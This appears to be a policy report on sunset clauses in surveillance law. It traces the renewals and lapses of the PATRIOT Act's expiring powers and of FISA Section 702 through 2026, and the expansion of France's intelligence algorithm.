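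Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps. Previously a FISA order had to name the phone company or landlord who would help with the surveillance, so a suspect could evade it by repeatedly changing phones. Section 206 let the court order help from companies that had not yet been identified. Criminal investigators had had a similar power since 1986, according to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), a Congressional Research Service study.

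The third power, the "lone wolf" provision, dates from 2004. It let the court approve surveillance of a foreigner suspected of international terrorism even if no evidence linked the suspect to a group or government. Its supporters cited Zacarias Moussaoui, whom FBI agents detained in August 2001 on an immigration charge. The FBI decided that it could not show a link to a foreign power and never asked the court for permission to search Moussaoui's laptop. Critics replied that existing law would have allowed the search. The Justice Department acknowledged in September 2009 that it had not yet used the provision in any investigation.

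### The first expiry and the 2006 renewal

Both houses passed renewal bills in July 2005, and in December the House approved a compromise between them by 251 votes to 174. Opponents blocked it in the Senate on 16 December, the day the press revealed that Bush had let the NSA eavesdrop on some Americans' international communications without court orders. Congress passed two stopgaps, which moved the expiry date to 3 February and then to 10 March 2006. The Senate approved the compromise by 89 votes to 10, and Bush signed it on 9 March.

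Yeh and Doyle (2006) report in *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005* that the reauthorization law made 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent. One of the 14 had weakened the "wall" that kept intelligence and criminal investigators from sharing information. Another was a safeguard that provided sanctions for officials who unlawfully disclosed surveillance material, so permanence did not always benefit the executive.

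Congress gave Sections 206 and 215 and the lone wolf provision a new expiry date of 31 December 2009, and tightened the conditions on the first two. Only three senior FBI officials could approve requests for library, medical, tax or gun sale records under Section 215, and businesses could challenge an order before a FISA judge. Agents using a roving wiretap under Section 206 normally had to tell the court within ten days of beginning surveillance at a new place. Both powers therefore count as renewed in narrower form. The lone wolf provision counts as renewed unchanged, although the renewal act let surveillance orders against foreigners run for longer.

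### How Section 215 came to cover everyone's calls

Another 2006 safeguard required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records it wanted were relevant to an investigation. This was stricter than the 2001 wording, but the government soon used the word "relevant" to justify collecting the phone records of millions of people it did not suspect of anything.

The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk shortly after September 11, without relying on Section 215. In 2006 the government asked the FISA court to approve the collection under that section. It argued that analysts looking for unknown associates of known terrorists could trace these contacts reliably only by searching a complete set of call records. The whole set was therefore relevant, it said, even though almost every record concerned an innocent person. The court agreed and ordered phone companies to supply the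 records. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

The text of Section 215 became narrower in 2006, while the government began using it far more broadly. A count of outcomes based on statutes would show just the narrowing, and only a small group of people could have corrected it at the time. The forecast's test for widening by interpretation would also have missed this case until 2013.

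### The short extensions

The three powers came up for renewal again at the end of 2009. Congress extended them for two months in a defence spending act, and then for a year in February 2010. The House passed the one-year extension by 315 votes to 97, and the Senate agreed without a recorded vote. In February 2011 Congress extended the powers for three months. In May 2011 it extended them for four years, to 1 June 2015, by 72 votes to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House. Neither the one-year nor the four-year extension changed what the powers allowed.

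Supporters thought the case for the three expiring provisions was obvious. Daniel Lungren, then a Republican congressman from California, called all three "critical" in *A Congressional Perspective on the PATRIOT Act Extenders*. Senator Ron Wyden, who had seen classified material on the government's use of Section 215, warned during the May 2011 debate that Americans would be angry when they learned how officials had secretly interpreted the law. He could not explain further without disclosing secrets, and the extension passed the same day.

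By 2015 Congress had renewed Section 215 seven times, including stopgap extensions, according to *Sunsets Need Sunshine*, a post on the national security law site Just Security. Under the counting rules used here, those seven renewals amount to three expiry decisions.

### Snowden, the court ruling and the 2015 lapse

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that revealed the bulk collection programme. The House passed a reform bill in May 2014, but in November it fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed in the Senate. Section 215 still had more than six months to run, so senators who opposed reform could block the bill without the section lapsing immediately.

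On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The judges held that the government had stretched "relevant" beyond any ordinary meaning by collecting records on the chance that they might be useful later. They did not order an immediate halt, partly because the expiry date was so close. The ruling did not bind the FISA court, but renewing Section 215 unchanged would have extended a law that, in the appeals court's view, had never authorised the programme, and would have invited more litigation.

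Six days later the House passed a new reform bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 votes to 88. Senate leaders wanted to extend the old provisions instead but could not get enough votes. All three powers expired on 1 June. The Senate passed the House bill by 67 votes to 32 the next day, and President Barack Obama signed it that evening.

The act kept Section 215 but required each request to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device. The term could not be a whole state, a zip code or a phone company. Phone companies now kept the records themselves, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain records of calls linked to a number it reasonably suspected of a connection with international terrorism. The order also covered the calls of anyone in contact with that number, so if a suspect had phoned a dentist, the NSA could obtain the records of the dentist's other calls.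 The act prohibited bulk collection through national security letters, which are FBI demands for records that need no judge's approval, and set up a panel of outside experts to advise the FISA court (King, 2026, *Patriot Act turns 25*).

Section 215 therefore counts as renewed in narrower form in 2015, and the roving wiretap and lone wolf provisions as renewed unchanged, all until 15 December 2019. The one-day gap does not count as a lapse because Congress restored the powers immediately. The gap also had little practical effect, since the 2001 act let investigators keep using the powers in cases begun before the expiry date. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had argued beforehand that even a lapse of a few weeks would make no significant difference.

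Letting Section 215 expire might not have restrained the government more than the reform did. Another Cato Institute article from that spring warned that the government could try to justify large-scale collection under other powers, whereas the USA FREEDOM Act restricted several at once. The NSA's collection before 2006 supports this concern because it did not rely on Section 215. But the act did not change other programmes, including the one under Section 702 of FISA, which had a later expiry date.

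### The 2020 lapse

The replacement for bulk collection did not work well. In June 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it was not entitled to, and that it was deleting three years' worth of records. By March 2019 it was reportedly considering ending the programme. Late that year Congress temporarily extended the expiring provisions again, to 15 March 2020.

On 11 March the House voted 278 to 136 for a bill to renew the three powers until December 2023, end the call records programme and bar the FBI from using Section 215 to collect phone location data. The House passed it without committee markup or floor amendments, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The powers expired on 15 March, before the Senate had voted on the bill. The next day the Senate passed a 77-day extension instead, according to FPRI's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken* (2020). The House never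 took up the extension, even when members returned to Washington to vote on the pandemic stimulus package.

Confidence in FISA then fell for a separate reason. On 31 March the Justice Department's inspector general reported problems in all 29 FBI applications for FISA surveillance in a sample, including inaccurate or unsupported claims, according to the Progressive Caucus Center's *USA FREEDOM Reauthorization Act*. In May the Senate voted 77 to 19 to amend the House bill to strengthen the role of the FISA court's outside advisers. An amendment to stop the FBI from collecting people's web browsing and search histories without a warrant failed with 59 votes to 37, one short of the 60 it needed. The Senate passed the amended bill by 80 to 16 on 14 May, according to LegiScan's *Votes*.

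President Donald Trump, who was angry about FBI surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened to veto the Senate's version, and some Democrats thought it too weak. On 28 May House leaders gave up on passing it, and the House voted 284 to 122 to negotiate a common text with the Senate. The negotiations never took place, and Congress has not revived the powers.

Two-thirds of the House members and five-sixths of the senators who voted had backed some form of renewal that spring. The powers expired because the two houses did not agree on a text that the president would sign. If Section 215 had been permanent, the same disagreement would have left it in force.

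| Expiry date | What Congress did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Two stopgaps, then a renewal in March 2006 | 14 sections made permanent; Sections 206 and 215 renewed narrower; lone wolf unchanged |
| 31 December 2009 | A stopgap, then one more year | All three renewed unchanged |
| 28 February 2011 | A stopgap, then four more years | All three renewed unchanged |
| 1 June 2015 | A one-day gap, then the USA FREEDOM Act | Section 215 renewed narrower; the other two unchanged |
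| 15 December 2019 | A stopgap to March 2020, then no agreement | All three lapsed |

### What investigators kept after 2020

The lapse restored FISA's records and wiretap provisions to their wording of 25 October 2001, so the FBI kept some power to demand records. An agent who opens an espionage case today can still ask the FISA court for a suspect's hotel or car rental records, but must give specific facts that connect the suspect to a foreign power. The agent can't use FISA to obtain records of the suspect's bookshop purchases.

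Agents can still use all three powers in older cases, because the 2001 exception covers any investigation that began before 15 March 2020 and any offence that took place before then. An investigation of a foreign intelligence service or a terrorist group can stay open for many years. If the FBI links a new suspect to one of these investigations, it may be able to use Section 215 as though the power had never expired. According to King, the government's April 2026 transparency report confirms that the exception remains available.

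Public figures give little indication of how much this exception matters. The Justice Department reported that the FISA court approved three applications for business records in 2025 and rejected none. Such a small number suggests that the lapse did little to hinder investigators, or that they turned to other tools.

Investigators kept several other powers when the expiring provisions lapsed. National security letters still give the FBI access to customer records from phone companies, banks and credit bureaus. Prosecutors can use subpoenas and ordinary roving wiretaps in criminal cases. The sections that Congress made permanent in 2006 also remain in force, including the one that weakened the wall between intelligence and criminal investigators.

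### Do sunset clauses entrench powers?

By early 2013 Congress had made most of the expiring provisions permanent and had renewed the rest every time. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, concluded that sunset clauses entrench the mistakes in the original law, the opposite of what their supporters hope. Legislators who worry that a security bill is excessive insist on an end date, which makes the bill easier to pass, but they seldom reconsider the policy seriously when the date arrives. Berman argues that this happens because supporters of sunset clauses make mistaken assumptions about how the world will have changed by then and underestimate the president's influence over counterterrorism policy.

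Renewal could also entrench a power by making it look legitimate, because a power that Congress approves again in a calmer year no longer seems to be a product of panic. The government argued in court that Congress had endorsed bulk collection by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The appeals court disagreed in 2015, because the programme was secret and Congress could not have endorsed an interpretation that many of its members did not know about. Opposition in the House did not fall steadily with repeated renewal either. There were 66 votes against the original act in 2001, 174 against the main renewal, 97 in 2010 and 153 in 2011. Party politics explains part of this pattern.

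The claim that sunset clauses help bills to pass is difficult to test. The original act won such large majorities that it would almost certainly have passed without an end date, though perhaps with narrower powers. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, objects that Berman mistakes correlation for cause. Lauenroth argues that Congress tends to overreact to attacks with or without a sunset clause, and that legislators add one because they suspect they are overreacting. The September 2001 authorisation of military force, which Lauenroth also considers badly flawed, had no end date. This example shows that legislators can overreach without a sunset clause, but an end date might still make them overreach further, as Berman argues.

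The claim about entrenchment is easier to check, because both lapses came after Berman's article. The 2015 decision counts against it. Reform failed in November 2014, when no deadline was near, but a similar bill passed the following June, when the alternative was losing the powers altogether. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that without the deadline the bulk programme might have survived intact. But the sunset clause had achieved little in 2010 and 2011, when the public did not know about the programme. *Sunsets Need Sunshine* sensibly concludes that reform needed both the expiry date and Snowden's disclosures. Even so, reform came only after the government had used Section 215 to collect phone records in bulk for nine years.

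The 2020 lapse contradicts Berman more directly, since three counterterrorism powers expired and were not restored. The cause was a procedural deadlock, not the careful review that supporters of sunset clauses promise. Losing the powers also mattered relatively little. The call records programme had already run into trouble, investigators could still use the powers in cases that predated the lapse, and there was no new attack on the scale of 2001 to make Congress act quickly.

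Berman's argument fits the 14 sections that Congress made permanent much better. Legislators accepted them in 2001 on a promise of later review, which happened only once. None of the 14 has faced an expiry decision since March 2006.

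## Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's expiring sections permanent, but it has never done so with Section 702 of FISA, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies. The power has had an end date since Congress first granted it in 2007. Congress renewed or replaced it at the first four expiry decisions. At the fifth, on 12 June 2026, it lapsed, but the agencies can lawfully keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

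### What the section authorises

For ordinary FISA surveillance, the government needs a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 dropped this requirement for foreigners abroad. To collect foreign intelligence, agencies may target anyone they reasonably believe to be outside the United States, except US citizens and permanent residents. Foreign intelligence covers foreign affairs as well as terrorism and espionage, so agencies could target an official at a foreign energy ministry whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. American phone, email and cloud companies must then hand over the official's messages. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news article that draws on official statistics.

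A court still reviews the programme, but only as a whole. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, and how they will handle and search the messages they collect. The FISA court either approves the certification for up to a year or orders changes, but does not rule on individual targets (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025). The government then sends each company a directive, which the company can challenge in the FISA court. A company that ignores its directive risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

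### How Americans' messages are swept in

Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702. But if a foreign energy official they are targeting exchanges emails with a consultant in Houston, they collect the consultant's messages too. Lawyers call this incidental collection. The government has not published an estimate of its volume, although an official privacy board has recommended that Congress require one.

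The main dispute is over FBI agents' power to search the collected messages for the consultant's name without a warrant. Reformers in both parties think this evades the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, answered that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they could show a court probable cause. In February 2025 a federal district court held that such searches generally need a warrant, but it let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

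The FBI's published count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that some participants in the 2026 debate worried that advanced AI would let agencies analyse sensitive personal data on a larger scale.

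### Expiry decisions from 2008 to 2024

Section 702 grew out of the NSA's warrantless eavesdropping, which the press revealed in December 2005. The Bush administration then asked the FISA court to approve it. In January 2007 the court authorised the surveillance as a programme, but in May it insisted on ruling on each target itself. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which was to expire after 180 days.

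The Protect America Act of 2007 let the attorney general authorise the collection of intelligence on people abroad for up to a year. The FISA court could reject the procedures for choosing targets only if the government's judgment of them was "clearly erroneous". The act expired in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with a law that contained Section 702.

The replacement was narrower. It limited this kind of collection to foreigners, covered the targeting of Americans abroad in separate sections and provided for fuller court review. It counts as a renewal even though five months separated the two laws.

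| Expiry date | What Congress did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Let the Protect America Act expire, then passed Section 702 in July | Renewed narrower |
| 31 December 2012 | Extended Section 702 for five years | Renewed unchanged |
| 31 December 2017 | A stopgap, then a renewal in January 2018 | Renewed narrower |
| 31 December 2023 | A stopgap in the defence act, then a two-year renewal in April 2024 | Renewed wider |
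| 20 April 2026 | Two stopgaps, then no agreement | Lapsed on 12 June, so far |

The January 2018 renewal required the government to write rules for searches and limited the FBI's use of the data in ordinary criminal cases. It also generally barred agencies from collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, but they could resume that collection after giving Congress 30 days' notice, so the narrowing was modest.

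In December 2023 Congress could not agree on reforms to Section 702, so it used the annual defence act to extend the section's expiry date to 19 April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024).

### The 2024 renewal: more companies and more purposes

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which became law on 20 April 2024, extended Section 702 for two years and widened the range of companies that must assist. Previously the government could send directives to phone companies, email and cloud services, and other communication providers with access to people's messages. The FISA court and its appeals court had reportedly ruled that one unnamed business did not fit this description. Congress then added any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or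 store communications.

On its face, the new wording could cover a firm that maintains the servers in an office block, even if it never handles anyone's email. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. Goitein described the result as a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. Defenders of the change point to the exemptions and note that a directive still makes sense only if the business can obtain foreigners' communications. Directives are secret, so outsiders cannot check how far the government has used the new wording.

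The act also expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to include information about the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. It lets officials vet any foreigner applying to travel to the United States by searching messages that agencies collected for other reasons. Before 2024, the executive branch had concluded that it could not run searches for vetting alone.

In the same act, Congress tightened the rules on searches. FBI agents need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before they search Section 702 data for an American's communications, except where life is at risk, and must record their reasons. With a few exceptions, they may no longer search solely to find evidence of a crime. Congress also banned collecting messages that only mention a target, without exceptions. Lawfare credits the act and the FBI's own corrective work with improving the bureau's compliance.

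This report counts the renewal as wider because it extended the power to more companies, subjects and uses, though someone who cared mainly about searches for Americans' data could reasonably count it as narrower. The House added the new provider definition and the drug provision as floor amendments on 12 April, a week before the expiry date. A renewal deadline gives an opening to people who want to expand the power as well as to reformers.

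### April 2026: three proposals and two stopgaps

Section 702 was due to expire again on 20 April 2026. The White House wanted an 18-month extension without changes and argued that military operations made it especially necessary. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* reproduces a statement in which President Donald Trump credited the power with contributing to success in Venezuela and Iran.

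Republican defections in the House defeated both a five-year extension and the 18-month one. PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* reports that after some 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking a longer extension, the House agreed by voice vote to ten more days, shortly after 2 a.m. on 17 April. The Senate accepted this, and the deadline moved to 30 April.

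On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal of Section 702 by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The bill required lawyers to approve targeted reviews of Americans' information and agents to justify each search in writing, but it did not require a warrant. Intentional misuse could bring up to five years in prison. Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which stopped the bill in the Senate, according to WYSU's *Congress passes stopgap plan for controversial spy tool* (2026). The next day the Senate sent back a 45-day extension, and the House passed it by 261 votes to 111.

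Senator Ron Wyden, who had hinted in 2011 at the secret interpretation of Section 215, agreed to support that extension in return for a promise that the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders would press the administration to publish a FISA court opinion of 17 March within 15 days. Wyden (2026) told colleagues in a letter on 3 June that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and referred them to a classified account. The administration had still not published the opinion in early December, so the public cannot judge whether Wyden's description is fair.

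### The June lapse

By early June the two parties seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no background in national security and had pursued allegations of mortgage fraud against some of Trump's opponents. The director helps write the yearly certification and sets policy for the agencies that use the data. Democrats who normally supported Section 702 said they would not renew it while Pulte was Trump's choice, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Senate Republican leader John Thune said publicly that the country did not need a "weaponized" director.

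On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension, to 2 July, by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans and nearly every Democrat against it and seven Democrats in favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse* (2026). House leaders had used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, but the bill did not get even half the votes. In *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin*, Jeffries, Clark and colleagues (2026) said they voted no because the bill lacked significant reforms and Pulte lacked the experience the law requires.

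The same afternoon, Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, but Pulte was still to serve for a short while. The House left for a recess, and Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June.

The law that set Section 702's expiry date repealed all of FISA's Title VII, including the sections on targeting Americans abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Those sections required agencies to obtain individual court orders, so the lapse ended that protection as well as the Section 702 surveillance power.

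### Why collection continues

When Congress created Section 702, it included a transition clause that keeps existing orders, authorisations and directives in force until their own end dates, even if the law expires first. The FISA court approved the latest certification on 17 March 2026, five weeks before the original deadline, so collection can continue for a year from the approval date. The companies' protection from lawsuits continues too.

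The FISA court had ruled on a similar clause in 2008, when Yahoo resisted a directive the government had issued under the Protect America Act, which had since expired. The court held that the directive was still valid and ordered Yahoo to comply. Congress later strengthened the clause, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026).

Some still saw risks in the lapse. Senator Mark Warner recalled that a couple of major companies had threatened to stop cooperating when the law nearly expired in 2024. Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, warned that the data would become "increasingly out of date". Crawford's warning would apply if collection had stopped, but the clause prevents that until March. Warner's concern is more serious, although companies have little reason to risk heavy fines when complying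 carries no legal risk. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept even a small risk that Congress could avoid.

Members of Congress did not act as though they expected an emergency. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said they would not be flying home if they saw a real threat (CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*). A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone* (2026) reported that they were in no rush to act, although Speaker Mike Johnson had warned that about 65 percent of the president's daily briefing depended on Section 702.

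From 17 March 2027, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, with evidence that the person is a foreign power or its agent. Agencies probably could not collect the energy official's messages unless they could do so outside the United States under other authority. Preparing hundreds of thousands of separate applications would be impractical, so most of the programme would end.

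### The push to use the defence bill

The director of national intelligence and the heads of the CIA and the Justice Department urged Congress in a November letter to restore the law. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico about a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office in January. The House had passed its version of that bill in July by only 216 votes to 212, and negotiators from both houses were working on a common text.

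Some Democrats also have a reason to hurry. Jim Himes, who strongly supports Section 702 and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee after the midterm elections, told The Hill that a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Reformers expect the same and would therefore prefer to wait. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November that adding the renewal at this stage, without adequate debate and a vote of its own, would be a serious failure. Guariglia (2026) notes in the EFF article *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* that supporters might use a government funding bill instead.

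Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reports no later decision. If the defence bill restores the section with its 2024 wording, this expiry decision will count as renewed unchanged, and the tally of outcomes will not show the June lapse. If no renewal passes, the decision will count as lapsed.

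### Did the sunset clause work?

Supporters of sunset clauses can point to the failed votes. In a year of war with Iran, Trump and the House leadership wanted a long renewal with few changes and could not get one. If Section 702 were permanent, the leadership could have kept critics' bills off the floor, but because of the sunset, the government's allies need a new law. Himes's impatience suggests how valuable this is to reformers. The 2018 and 2024 limits on FBI searches also came at renewals, and by its own count the FBI made 94 percent fewer of those searches in 2025 than in 2022.

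This case has weaknesses. The immediate cause of the lapse was a dispute over Pulte's appointment, and without it a three-year renewal with no warrant requirement might well have passed. The 2020 lapse of the three PATRIOT Act powers also resulted more from deadlock than from careful review. The Section 702 lapse has also not yet stopped any collection.

The opposing view is that a power can continue after the law behind it expires, and so far the facts support it. Agencies could keep collecting as before for nine months after the law ended. The timing in 2026 was not accidental, as the FISA court had also reportedly renewed its approval on 5 April 2024, two weeks before that year's deadline. A government that obtains a new certification shortly before each expiry date can keep collecting for almost a full year after that date.

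Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who support the power, also looked for a way around the deadline. On 6 June they asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies find other methods of collection and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. An order like that would bring back something like the situation before 2007, when the president relied on claims of executive authority instead of FISA. There is no public sign of such an order. Crawford also pointed out that the database would remain searchable after the lapse.

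The transition clause softened the lapse, but it probably also helped to cause it. Legislators could reject the June extension because they knew that surveillance would not stop immediately. The threat of an abrupt stop usually favours renewal, since few members want blame for an attack that follows. The clause removed that fear, and with it some of the pressure to accept whatever bill the leadership offered. It also meant that the government did not have to concede a warrant requirement quickly.

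The clause therefore did more to postpone the dispute than to settle it. Unlike the PATRIOT Act's exception for old investigations, which has no end date, this clause expires. If Congress lets 17 March pass without renewing Section 702, or requires a warrant as a condition of renewal, the sunset clause will have had a real effect. If Congress renews Section 702 unchanged in the defence bill, the agencies will have passed an expiry date without losing a day of collection.

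## Algorithmic surveillance in France

France is the closest precedent for emergency powers that involve AI because it has put end dates on automated analysis, whereas the American sunset clauses covered wiretaps and demands for records. Since 2015 French intelligence services have been able to scan communications data for suspicious patterns, and in 2023 Parliament let police use AI to analyse camera footage for the Paris Olympics. Both began as trials with an expiry date. Parliament later made part of the 2015 measure permanent, and two laws of August 2026 widened both measures.

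### How the intelligence algorithm works

The technique that French officials call "the algorithm" looks for people who fit a pattern of behaviour, rather than starting with a suspect as most surveillance does. A hypothetical rule might flag any phone that contacts a server hosting terrorist propaganda and then changes its SIM card twice in a week.

An intelligence service drafts such rules with the CNCTR, the independent commission that oversees surveillance, and the GIC, the office under the prime minister that carries it out. The design takes about 18 months, according to the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), the committee of deputies and senators that follows the intelligence services. The prime minister authorises the algorithm after receiving the commission's opinion. If the prime minister overrules an unfavourable opinion, the algorithm cannot start until the Conseil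 d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled.

The GIC runs the rules on connection data from telecoms networks, which show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Under the current statute, *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026*, it must immediately destroy all data that the rules do not flag. A match produces an alert that does not name the person. To identify them, the service needs a second authorisation, and it then has 60 days to use the data. An algorithm's first authorisation lasts two months. Each renewal request must state how many alerts the algorithm produced and how relevant they were.

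Members of the delegation saw the classified rules of some algorithms and concluded that the technique is not mass surveillance, because the services build no lasting database and cannot see the data that the software searches. That is a fair account of what officers see, but the software still processes the data of people whom nobody suspects, and even an accurate rule can flag mostly innocent people. For example, if a rule covered 50 million phone lines, caught all ten real plotters and wrongly flagged one line in 100,000, it would produce 510 alerts, 500 of them about innocent people. The real proportion depends on the rules, and only officials who see the alerts can check it.

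The delegation counted eight algorithms launched since 2017, two of them in 2025. Six were still running in May 2026. Not all had produced the results the services hoped for, but the delegation thought it too early for firm conclusions because the rules take time to adjust. The number of algorithms is a poor measure of the technique's reach, since a single algorithm can process the data of a very large number of people. Ordinary targeted surveillance covered an average of 22,571 people a year over the commission's first decade (CNCTR, 2025).

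### From trial to permanent power

Parliament authorised the algorithm in the Intelligence Act of 24 July 2015, six months after gunmen attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and a kosher supermarket in Paris. The services could use it only to prevent terrorism, and only until the end of 2018. The CNCTR traces the demand for a new intelligence law to a parliamentary report of May 2013, which called for putting the services' existing methods on a legal footing and extending their means. The attacks helped to pass a law that officials already wanted, just as a shock helped to pass the Pentagon's environmental requests.

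The services took two years to launch their first algorithm. In October 2017, with almost no results to judge, Parliament extended the trial to the end of 2020. In December 2020 it added one more year because the pandemic had delayed the debate. On 30 July 2021 it removed the end date.

In 2020 the intelligence services acknowledged that the algorithms had produced limited results, partly, they said, because the law let them analyse only a narrow range of data. The 2021 law therefore made the technique permanent and extended it to full web addresses. It also authorised a trial of intercepting satellite communications.

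In July 2024 Parliament let the services also use the algorithm to detect foreign interference and threats to national defence, on trial until 1 July 2028. If Parliament does nothing, the services will lose these new purposes but keep the original one, which is permanent.

### The state of emergency becomes ordinary law

The laws of 2017, 2020 and 2021 that prolonged the use of the algorithm also moved powers from France's state of emergency into ordinary law. President François Hollande declared the emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, when attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. It allowed police to search homes and put people under house arrest without a judge's prior approval.

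Parliament extended the emergency six times, for between two and seven months each time. The May 2016 extension narrowed the emergency's scope by dropping the searches, but the July 2016 one brought them back a week after a lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council, the court that checks laws against the French constitution, had struck down the power to copy computer data during searches. The July law restored that power but required a judge to approve any use of the data.

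The emergency ended on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a counterterrorism law that kept milder versions of four of its powers. Officials could still set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict suspects' movements and search homes, but a judge now had to approve each search, and suspects could move around at least their own town instead of being confined to their homes. The powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them by seven months, then made them permanent in July 2021. The Council struck out one addition, which would have let officials monitor people for up to two years after their release from prison for terrorism offences.

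France's experience here fits the ratchet claim fairly well. The powers shrank after the crisis, but not to their earlier level. Higgs's stricter test also depends on whether Parliament would soon have passed something similar anyway, which nobody can settle, though France had repeatedly strengthened its counterterrorism laws before 2015.

### Web addresses and the June 2025 ruling

A full web address can reveal what a person reads. An analyst learns little from a record that a phone connected to a hospital's website, but the address of the hospital's page on HIV treatment reveals something close to the content of the visit. Web addresses therefore mix connection data, which the algorithm had always used, with content, which it was not supposed to use.

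In spring 2025 Parliament passed a law against drug trafficking. Its Article 15 would have let the services use the algorithm against organised crime, but the Constitutional Council struck it down on 12 June, according to a summary by the Sénat, the upper house. The Council objected that the software could analyse, on a large scale, data that might reveal the content of people's communications. The ruling also undermined the 2021 permission to use web addresses against terrorism.

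The government came back in 2026 with narrower wording, in a bill that mainly raised military spending. The algorithm may now process full web addresses only where strictly necessary, and only if an address

- leads to material connected with the threat;
- leads to material that the services have serious reasons to think someone is using for the threat;
- has technical features that could reveal the threat.

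A propaganda page fits the first description, and an address whose structure is typical of a cyberattack fits the last. The delegation supported the new wording because it judged that separating the connection data in an address from the content was technically impracticable and would make the tool much less useful.

Green deputies wanted to delete the last category. In *Amendement N°CL21*, Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues called it particularly broad and argued that it continued a scheme the Council had struck down for processing everyone's data without distinction. The committee rejected the amendment. Their objection has some force, because software may have to examine an address to tell whether it has a suspicious feature. The first two categories are easier to limit, since the services can list the sites in advance. The Council ruled on the whole law on 6 August 2026, and the last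 category is in the text that Macron signed ten days later.

### The current end dates of the algorithm

Besides repairing the ruling's damage, the August 2026 law let the services use the algorithm against organised crime after all, but only for trafficking in drugs, arms and explosives, and laundering the proceeds, where the offence carries a ten-year sentence. It also extended the trial purposes by a year.

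From 1 July 2029, unless Parliament acts, the algorithm will again serve only to prevent terrorism. Web addresses will remain available for that purpose, because the provision taking effect that day removes only the other threats. The use of web addresses, which the Council rejected in June 2025, has thus become a permanent part of the counterterrorism power under tighter conditions, and the debate about expiry concerns only the newer purposes.

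The law also requires the government to report on how the algorithm performs. One report, on foreign interference and defence, was due before 1 July 2026, six weeks before the law existed, so legislators probably carried the date over from the 2024 law. The other, which also covers organised crime, is due by 1 January 2029. A classified version describing the algorithms goes to the delegation. Parliament will have six months to use the 2029 report before the trial purposes expire. It had no such chance in 2026, when it extended and widened the trial before its effects had fully appeared, according to the delegation.

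European law could still limit the extension. The EU's Court of Justice considered the French algorithm in its 2020 La Quadrature du Net judgment and accepted automated analysis of everyone's connection data only under limits like those it set for general storage of that data. France could argue that the largest trafficking networks now threaten the state itself, but a drug case is harder to fit into the court's definition of national security than a terrorist plot.

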